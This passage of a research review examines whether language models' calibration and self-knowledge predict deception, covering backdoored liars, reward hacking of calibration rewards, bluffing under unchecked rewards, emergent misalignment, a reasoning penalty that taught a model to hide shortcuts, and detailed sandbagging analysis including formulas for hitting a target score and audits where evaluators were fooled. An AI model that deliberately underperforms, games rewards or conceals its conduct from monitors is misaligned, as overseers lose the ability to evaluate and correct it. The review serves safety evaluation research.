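and its AUROC is 0.76. By both measures the liar looks better than the honest model. Yet anyone who read the individual ratings would find all 100 lies at once.

Training installed 100 false answers in the third model, which rates each of them 90%, as it does all its other answers. Its scores are identical to those of the honest, overconfident model, and its individual ratings don't distinguish the false answers from the rest either.

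Real ratings are less clear-cut, but the likelihood ratio used earlier for calibration scores also works for a single answer. When asked about its MASK answers in fresh conversations, Qwen put 69% of the deceptive ones and 6% of the others in the lowest belief category, so a rating in that category has a likelihood ratio of about 11.5. If an evaluator starts with a 25% probability that an answer is deceptive, a lowest-category rating raises it to about 79%, and any higher rating lowers it to about 10%. If only 1% of answers are deceptive, a lowest-category rating raises the probability to about 10%, so most answers with that rating would not be deceptive.

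The ratio varies a lot between models and benchmarks. On DeceptionBench, it was about 6.5 for GLM, 4 for Qwen and 2 for GPT-OSS. It would presumably be close to 1 for the backdoored Qwen with the name trigger. Asad and colleagues didn't test any model trained to manipulate its ratings.

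## Experiments that retrain models and measure confidence and conduct

To test whether calibration and conduct are connected, researchers would have to use training to change one and then measure both. Most experiments so far measure either a model's confidence or its conduct, but not both.

### Training that makes calibration worse

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant. Each version answered the same 22,267 trivia questions. The researchers measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the table, a near-certain error is a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence.

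| Model | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Near-certain errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 0.097, 0.378 | 97, 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 0.042, 0.400 | 50, 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 0.018, 0.262 | 38, 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 0.017, 0.264 | 56, 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 0.066, 0.371 | 104, 2,061 |

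Calibration got much worse in every pair, partly because accuracy fell. For Mistral Nemo, ECE rose by about 25 points while accuracy fell by 10, so most of the rise comes from higher confidence. Measuring how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning also no longer helped tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 in the base models to 0.51 after post-training.

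Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but by their figures the chat format plays a larger role than that implies. In a separate comparison, they removed this format, which marks the turns of a conversation. Before post-training, Mistral 7B made 63 errors in which it was nearly certain of its answer. Afterwards it made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, so about half of the increase remained when the format was removed. About a third remained for Qwen3 8B and about a seventh for Llama 3 8B.

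The study measures factual errors, not harmful conduct. But as in the earlier comparison of base and chat models, training that probably made the models better at refusing dangerous requests also worsened their calibration, here raising ECE as much as fifteenfold. An evaluator who treated poor calibration as a warning sign would have preferred the versions without that training. The result applies only to token probabilities, and chat models' stated confidence is often better calibrated.

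Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by limiting how strongly training can push a model to prefer one answer over another. This cut the errors Mistral 7B made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with the standard method, without lowering its scores on general reasoning tests. The models trained by the two methods would be a good pair for a test of deception, since they differ mainly in overconfidence.

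In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3 8B towards a bad propensity, sycophancy, and measured its calibration. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Words expressing certainty added up to 0.5. Sahoo trained a control model on ordinary trivia with correct answers.

On 1,000 exam questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to be sycophantic. The rise of 0.006 over the original could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the title, which Sahoo expects from stronger training. After a standard correction to the probabilities, the sycophancy-trained model had an ECE of 0.042, slightly worse than the control's 0.037 but better than the original model's 0.060.

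This is weak evidence that sycophancy and calibration are unrelated. The main results don't include a rate of sycophancy after training, so the model may not have become much more sycophantic. Before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The measure of confidence was also a poor match for the training, because the reward encouraged confident wording, while the test used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A to D on questions where no user had offered an opinion.

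### Rewarding a model for calibration

Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for being right and subtracted its Brier loss. It needs both parts. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. Without the reward for correctness, only $-p(1-p)$ is left. This is zero when the model is certain to be right, and also when it is certain to be wrong. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer expects to lose 0.24 by giving it honestly. It loses nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

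Models do learn this trick. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports it for several rewards.

In these 2026 experiments, models trained with only the Brier score or the logarithmic score as their reward got almost no answers right. One small Qwen model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A model that gets every answer wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. It is also exploiting its reward and performing far below its ability, so in this case training for calibration produced the kind of conduct evaluators worry about. Evaluators would notice the problem if they checked the model's accuracy.

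A partial version would be harder to spot. Damani and colleagues point out that adding a reward for correctness doesn't fix the logarithmic score. With equal weights, the expected reward for an honest answer is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. A model that maximized this reward would answer the easy questions properly and miss the harder ones on purpose. To an evaluator, it would look like a well-calibrated model that knew less.

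Damani and colleagues used the Brier score, which avoids this problem, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

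| Training | ECE on the trained kind of question | ECE on other questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |

The improvement in calibration partly carried over to new kinds of question, while rewarding only correctness worsened calibration on them. The pattern was similar for models trained on mathematics, whose ECE on other subjects was 0.25 with the calibration reward and 0.49 without it. Errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large.

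*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is the same reward in a different form, since $2q-q^2=1-(1-q)^2$. Training with it reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same. Strongly overconfident errors fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%.

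Calibration training mostly sharpened an existing confidence signal and left the rest of the model's internal representations much as they were. If that is typical, such training mainly changes how a model reports its uncertainty, and there is little reason to expect it to change whether the model sabotages a task.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This scoring rewards a model for admitting a probable failure before anyone has found it. Evaluators would want similar admissions from a model that had misbehaved, although the failures in this experiment were honest mistakes about facts.

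The main experiments in both papers use questions on which a model gains nothing by lying. There seems to be no published test of whether calibration training makes a model less likely to deceive people or exploit flaws in its grading. Such a test would take little effort, because Damani and colleagues have released models trained from the same base with and without the calibration reward. Running both through MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, would show whether the better-calibrated one lies less. The two are about equally accurate, so a difference in capability would be unlikely to explain the result.

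### When bluffing pays better than trying

Calibration rewards rely on an answer key that covers every report. In other tasks, a developer can check only one of the two possible verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns from such tasks.

Suppose a model must classify a piece of code as correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the code fails, and a program can check that input. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they can reveal bugs but can't rule them out, so training rewards that answer without checking it. When the code has a bug that the tests miss, the model is always rewarded for bluffing with the answer "correct".

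Let $b$ be the payment for saying "correct", $r$ the payment for a bug report that passes the check, and $p$ the chance that a bug report passes. On buggy code, an attempt to find the bug earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$. Bluffing should win when

$$\frac{pr}{b}<1$$

For example, let $r=1$, $b=0.75$ and $p=0.6$, so that $pr/b=0.8$. The training method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. If a group of eight answers contains six attempts and two bluffs, the average expected reward is

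$$\frac{6\times 0.60+2\times 0.75}{8}=0.6375$$

A bluff earns 0.1125 more than this and an attempt earns 0.0375 less on average, so training makes bluffs more common and leaves fewer attempts to learn from in the next round. But the model also gets better at finding bugs as it trains. If its success rate reaches 80% before the attempts disappear, $pr/b$ rises to 1.07 and training starts to favor attempts again. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of attempts.

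Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models in seven settings: four versions of a logic puzzle, two code models, and school mathematics problems where the verdict that needs no checking is "I don't know". They measured honesty as the share of relevant items on which the model gave the honest verdict, and counted it as collapsed if this share was 20% or less at the end of a run. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started with a ratio above 1.

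In some runs with a ratio just below 1, the model improved soon enough for honesty to recover. At a ratio of 0.95 on one of the puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. To check that improvement was the reason, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but improving didn't increase it. Below the threshold, honesty survived in five of nine ordinary runs and collapsed in all nine control runs.

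The ratio predicts how a run ends better than how it begins. Half the programs are correct, and training on those makes the model readier to say "correct" about buggy ones too. The condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the relative influence of the items where the unchecked verdict is right. That influence shrinks as the model settles on its answers to those items. Until then, honesty can fall even at a ratio above 1. On one puzzle, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then recovered to at least 94%. On code, at a ratio of 1.25, it dropped almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped. An evaluator who tested the code model during that dip would have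 found that it habitually bluffed, although its reward favored honesty in the long run.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily also backfired. At a ratio of 2, the two code models judged 79% and 78% of correct programs to be correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, those figures fell to 45% and 52%, and the models reported bugs in the rest. This fits the theoretical ceiling of around 2.2.

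The mathematics setting is closer to calibration. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Such penalties discourage guessing, but once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, a model that is right 70% of the time gets more reward by never answering than by always answering. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but had stopped by about 9, when it said "I don't know" to many questions it could have answered.

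The order of training also matters, so two models that finish training on the same reward can behave very differently. One puzzle model was first rewarded only for answers that passed a check. It then stayed at least 67% honest under a reward whose ratio, for the original model, was 0.92. Under that same reward, the original model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15%.

Models whose honesty had collapsed on the puzzles still represented the truth internally. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked the puzzles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles at stake, matching the models' false verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's probes for trained lies had a similar problem with their cutoffs.

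Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure confidence, but calibration could miss this kind of bluffing. If half the programs in a test are correct, a model that calls every program correct with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The rewards and the model's success rate predicted its conduct much better, and a developer knows both. An outside evaluator might learn more from seeing the reward than from a calibration score. The exact threshold probably won't apply to frontier models, since the models tested had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the most common version of GRPO also rescales rewards, which shifts the threshold.

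### Which bad behaviors increase together

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can use it to see whether false answers and harmful conduct increase together.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors in the resulting 104 models. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and leaves out those that share a subject with the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers instead of bad ones.

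They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of bad responses before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise in deception from 70% to 82% is therefore a shift of 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each behavior's shift and the average shift across behaviors.

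| Behavior | Average shift | Average shift in controls | Correlation with overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.90 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.65 |
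| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.59 |

The behaviors mostly rose together. After the researchers removed differences between datasets, a single component accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the shifts. Deception dominated the next component, so deception varied more independently than most of the other behaviors.

The correlations in the table compare each behavior with the overall shift, not with another behavior. But the formula for the limits on three correlations, used earlier for capability, gives a rough answer for pairs. It puts the correlation between hallucination and dangerous content somewhere from 0.50 to 0.97, and that between hallucination and deception from 0.30 to 0.90. (This assumes that all the figures come from the same fine-tuned models, which is only approximately true.)

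The eight models' average shifts show the same pattern. Ranking the models by their shift in hallucination gives almost the same order as ranking them by their shift in dangerous content, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between hallucination and deception is 0.48, which could easily be chance with only eight models. Gemma 4 31B is the clearest exception. Its deception shift was 0.425, but its hallucination shift was 0.001, so an evaluator who monitored only its false answers would have seen almost no change.

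That figure is somewhat uncertain because the AI judges agreed only moderately with a human about which answers were deceptive. Judging errors could make the link between deception and the other behaviors look weaker than it is.

Hallucination is also different from miscalibration. Domingues and colleagues compared answers with a reference and did not ask for confidence. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% gives twice as many false answers, but it is as well calibrated as before if its stated confidence falls from 80% to 60% too. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the retrained Qwen's average belief ratings barely changed, which is a reason to doubt that a model's confidence would change with its conduct.

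The training data may also explain why hallucination tracks the overall shift in this experiment. Six of the 13 datasets consist of incorrect advice on subjects such as cars, careers and law, so a model trained on them may have learned to give false answers on other subjects too, such as history. Hallucination would then be a good measure of how thoroughly the training worked, but it might not predict harmful conduct in a model that acquired its propensities some other way.

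Models trained to misbehave can get the same score on a test of misconduct and still behave differently. Many studies summarize emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. If a direct measure of misconduct can't distinguish such models, a calibration score is unlikely to.

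### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reports about its conduct without improving the conduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accidental case of this at Google. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts to earn reward without properly doing the task also acted on the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

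Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of such a penalty by analyzing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for them would have shown a large improvement. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

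If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention shortcuts less often.

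The penalty discouraged admissions even when they were accurate. A Brier reward is safer because it compares each report with an answer key and penalizes both underconfidence and overconfidence. But to train a model this way to state the probability that it has just cheated, a developer would need a reliable cheating detector to supply the answer key. If the detector missed the cheating, a false denial would earn full reward, just as an unchecked "correct" did in the experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov.

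## Self-knowledge of ability and deliberate underperformance

Self-knowledge could make harmful plans more likely to succeed by helping a model choose when to act. It could also help a model choose how far to underperform when sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability on an evaluation.

To choose when to act, a model must give higher estimates to the tasks it can do than to the ones it can't. AUROC measures how well it does this. To choose how far to underperform, it mostly needs the overall level of its estimates to be right. A model that gives every task a 50% chance of success and succeeds at half of them can't use those estimates to choose when to act, but it can work out quite precisely how many questions to fail.

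### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, they showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems and asked them to estimate the chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The models then tried the problems in separate conversations. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its estimate.

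Every model predicted that it would solve more problems than it did, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and discrimination seemed to improve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The Claude models also started from a worse position, and most of them discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

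The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from the second half of 2025, so the results may not hold for today's best models.

### Contracts for one dollar

The second experiment put a price on failure. A model received nine coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned one dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. If the chance of success is $p$, accepting earns on average

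$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1$$

so a model that is indifferent to risk should accept whenever $p$ is above one half.

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of nine doable and undoable tasks. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, as does declining every contract, while accepting only the doable ones earns an average of 50 cents per contract. The model could see earlier contracts and their outcomes, and was instructed to learn from its failures.

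Claude Sonnet 3.5 sharply reduced the share of contracts it accepted, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about zero, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

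The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so they were barely better than before at telling which tasks they could do. They already had some of that ability, but overconfidence had kept them from using it. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), a companion post with an earlier version of the analysis, reports that GPT-4.1 would accept every contract and earn nothing if it took its own estimates at face value. It would earn about 10 cents per contract if someone who knew its record set its confidence threshold for accepting contracts at 97%.

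Each reply contained both an estimate and a decision, so the researchers could check whether the two fitted together. For each level of winnings $w$, they found the estimate $p_T$ above which a model accepted. At exactly $p_T$ it should be indifferent, so its utility $u$ must satisfy

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A threshold of 0.8, for example, means that losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk and kept to such thresholds fairly consistently, so a small fall in their estimates could lead them to turn down many more contracts. This consistency suggests that stated confidence guides what models do, although it is easy to be consistent when writing the estimate and the decision side by side.

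### Longer tasks and newer models

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls each (running a command, for instance). After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. For most models, these estimates didn't improve as the work progressed, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their estimates at first, but then they slowly gained confidence on the other tasks too. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the rest.

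Later studies mostly confirm the overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harder software tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and had a second copy of each model estimate the first copy's chances of success. After reading the finished work, the second copies predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%. The true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

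Unlike the Sonnet models, these models became less confident as the work went on. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, 10 points too low. But the doubt was about as strong on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so it was of little use for predicting which would succeed. The two studies also differ in who judged the work. In the earlier one, each model assessed its own progress.

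Timing made more difference on long web-research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated confidence of five open models had an average AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through a task and 0.85 at the end. The agents' early confidence was often about a line of search they later abandoned. An agent deciding whether to begin something risky would need a reliable estimate much sooner.

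As in the first experiment, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their success before starting work, this time on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 points. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. These results are consistent with overconfidence shrinking as capability grows, but three models are too few to establish it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models' confidence in answers they had already given, reports that newer models are not always better calibrated.

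Developers can probably train overconfidence away. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent practised household tasks in a text simulation and received a reward for forecasting its own success accurately. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its forecasts fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved as many tasks as before. Its forecasts improved mostly because it learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it would fail. A company might want this so that the agent can hand those tasks to a person, but the same knowledge would also help a model sandbag.

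### Aiming for a target score

The companion post works out what overconfidence would do to a model that tried to sandbag. Suppose the model wants a score of $T$ and sees one question at a time, knowing nothing about the others. It estimates its chance of getting question $i$ right as $\hat p_i$. If it answers properly with probability $a_i$ and otherwise fails on purpose, it expects to get the question right with probability $a_i\hat p_i$. Setting this equal to the target gives

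$$a_i=\frac{T}{\hat p_i}$$

What it actually scores depends on its true chances $p_i$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T}{\hat p_i}\,p_i$$

Take a target of 0.35, estimates of 0.9 and a true ability of 0.5. The model answers properly on 0.35/0.9, or 39%, of the questions and gets half of those right:

$$0.35\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.19$$

It aimed for 35% and scored 19%, because it sacrificed questions on the assumption that it would get nearly all the others right.

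A calibrated model would hit the target score $T$ on average. Of the questions it estimates it has a chance $c$ of getting right, it tries to answer a share $T/c$ and gets a share $c$ of those right, so it scores $(T/c)\times c=T$ at every level of confidence. (This requires $c$ to be at least $T$. On harder questions, it would score below $T$ even if it always tried.) On a test of 1,140 questions, luck would move the score by more than 3 points only about one time in twenty. A model that gave every question the same accurate estimate would do just as well, even though its AUROC of 0.5 means its estimates don't separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

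Discrimination starts to matter if the model can see the whole test first. It then answers the questions it is surest of until its expected score reaches the target, and deliberately fails the rest. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of answering each question in one half of the test correctly, and gets 70% of them right when it tries. For the other half, it estimates 85% and gets 30% right. Its average estimate is still 0.9 and its ability still 0.5. It scores 19% as before if it works one question at a time, but 26% if it sees the whole test first, because it then chooses questions it is better at.

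Barkan and colleagues used the models' real estimates and results on the Python problems to calculate what each model would have scored under both versions. No model actually sandbagged. With GPT-4.1's score as the target, every model would have scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model in the comparison, and Claude Opus 4 would have looked worse than GPT-4o mini. When the target was 70% of a model's own score, the newer and stronger Claude models would have come closer to it than the older ones, while the other two families showed no trend.

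The formula also roughly predicts how newer models would do. The table assumes that a model assigns every task the average of the estimates it made in advance. The last column shows the share of its target that the model would then reach, calculated from the studies' figures.

| Model | Tasks | True success | Average estimate | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 22% | 99% | 22% |
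| Qwen3.5 9B | Command line | 22% | 63% | 35% |
| Tmax 9B | Command line | 32% | 56% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | 62% | 77% | 81% |

If GLM-5.2 aimed for 40%, it would score about 32%. An evaluator might be disappointed by that score but would hardly be suspicious. These figures are approximate because real estimates vary from task to task, but they suggest that evaluators can't rely on the severe undershooting seen in the 2025 models.

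### Tests with room to undershoot

If a model can answer every question on a test, its true chance of answering each one correctly is 1, so it cannot overestimate its chances. It hits any target score exactly if it estimates each chance at 1, but estimates of 0.9 make it overshoot, scoring 39% when it aims for 35%.

The same reasoning limits undershooting on other tests. An estimate can't exceed 1, so a model working one question at a time never scores less than $T$ times its true ability. A model that could get 97% on a test and aims for 35% will score at least 34%, however overconfident it is. With the same target, a model that could get only 50% might score as little as 17.5%.

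An easy test therefore cannot reveal overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues recommend that regulators set thresholds on tests with a wide range of difficulty, including questions that no current model can answer. They also advise minimizing the information that could help the model correct its estimates. The contract game supports that advice, since some models became much choosier after seeing a few of their own failures. Test designers should therefore consider leaving out running scores.

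Undershooting wouldn't defeat the purpose of sandbagging, though. If a regulation applies to models that score 40% or more, a model that aims for 35% and gets 19% still avoids it. An honest model with an ability of 19% would get the same score, so the low score only helps an evaluator detect sandbagging if they have good reason to expect a higher one, for instance from the results of smaller models or from related tests.

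### Failing the right number of questions

The calculation generously assumes that the model can randomize perfectly, fail any question it chooses to and recognize a test. It also assumes that the model gets no help and naively takes its own estimates at face value, although its training data may include claims that language models are overconfident.

Researchers can check some of this by telling models to underperform. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could hit a requested score fairly accurately on questions they could otherwise answer perfectly. The formula predicts this result for a true ability of 100%.

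More recent models did much worse in a November 2026 test. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
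| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | no result |

Overconfidence can't explain these misses. Both models could answer about 97% of the questions, so by the formula a request for 40% should have produced a score of at least 37%. They seem to have had trouble getting the right share of questions wrong, and mostly either tried or didn't. If that is typical, the calculation overstates how well even a perfectly calibrated model could sandbag, at least when its only guidance is a percentage in a prompt.

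The lowest scores are also evidence in themselves. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers and picks letter $c$ with probability $q_c$, while $p_c$ is the share of questions whose right answer is $c$. Its expected score is

$$\sum_c p_c\,q_c\ \ge\ \min_c p_c$$

which was 23.7% on this test. Three right answers out of 250 is far below that, so the model must have used what it knew about the right answers to avoid them. A score above the limit, on the other hand, is no evidence of honest effort.

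Small models may fail to underperform even when told to. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, instructed three of them to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, and none fell significantly below chance in any of four subjects. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama favored options E and F wherever the right answer was, so its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose answer was E. Qwen was able to avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely option instead, which brought its accuracy as low as 2.4%.

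With help from people, a model can underperform without knowing its own abilities. Gan and colleagues adjusted the weights of a small open model and measured how its score changed. They could then bring its score on new questions of the same kind to within 1.9 points of a chosen target, on average. A calibration test of the model would reveal nothing about a developer who did this.

### Whether evaluators notice

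In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could identify models that deliberately underperform. They used two teams, both drawn from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The trigger let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the ability being tested. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

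They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored Cedar's performance. It would also have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points on the one task where it underperformed, but they ran out of time to try it. The method also sometimes improved harmless models by 10 points, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a trained-in trigger may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of some goal.

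One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model that the evaluators already knew and trusted, padded to look larger. They expected it to do better than the small model, and when it scored low, they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They may have exaggerated, because the rules of the game rewarded bold answers. An evaluator who treats a lower score than expected as a sign of sandbagging could make the same mistake with any model that is weaker than it looks.

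The game did not test the undershooting calculation. Both sandbaggers had learned in training to perform like a weaker model, so neither had to estimate its own ability or aim for a particular score. A model trained this way could be badly calibrated and still get a believable score.

Sandbagging would also distort a calibration test run on the same tasks. Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks and forecasts that score, but deliberately solves only 35%. It looks overconfident by 15 points, much like the honest models in the studies above. If it forecasts 35% instead, it looks perfectly calibrated, just like an honest model that can solve only 35%.

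In all these studies, the reason to underperform came from the researchers, who requested underperformance, trained it in or assumed it in a calculation. The target $T$ in the formula is an input, and a model's estimates of its own ability don't determine whether it has such a target. Two models with the same accurate estimates could score 50% and 35% because only the second was trying to look weak. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to, but OpenAI reports that it was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

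The fact that a model predicts its own successes well therefore gives an evaluator no new reason to think that it is sandbagging. But a believable low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is less reassuring from that model than from an overconfident one, because an overconfident model that was sandbagging would probably miss its target score by more.

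## Tests of whether models can forecast their own harmful behaviour

An evaluator could also ask a model how it would behave. The answer is a self-prediction, which can be well or badly calibrated whether the behaviour is good or bad.

### Why calibration on facts may not carry over

*Position* (2026) treats ordinary confidence as a kind of self-description, because a model that states 70% confidence is describing its own likely performance. A well-calibrated model might therefore also be good at describing its own conduct.

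A model's forecasts of its own accuracy and of its own harmful behaviour draw on different evidence. Training data contain a great deal about which claims are true and which questions are hard, but very little about how the particular model behaves, because people wrote most of the text before the model existed. The data do include a lot of writing about AI assistants in general. Developers also train assistants to present themselves as safe, which could lower their forecasts of harm without affecting their confidence in their answers to chemistry questions.

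In one respect, a model's forecasts of its own behaviour are easier to check than its confidence in its answers. *Position* points out that a model can't work out by itself whether its answers are correct, since that takes an answer key. Evaluators can check a forecast of behaviour by running the model 100 times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. But they most want forecasts for situations that are expensive or impossible to stage.

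A choice stated in the middle of a task can strongly affect what a model does next, unlike a forecast made in a separate conversation. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers inserted either a harmful or a harmless choice into a model's context just before it acted. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful choice and 3% of the time after the harmless one.

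### Nine evaluations and fifteen ways to predict them

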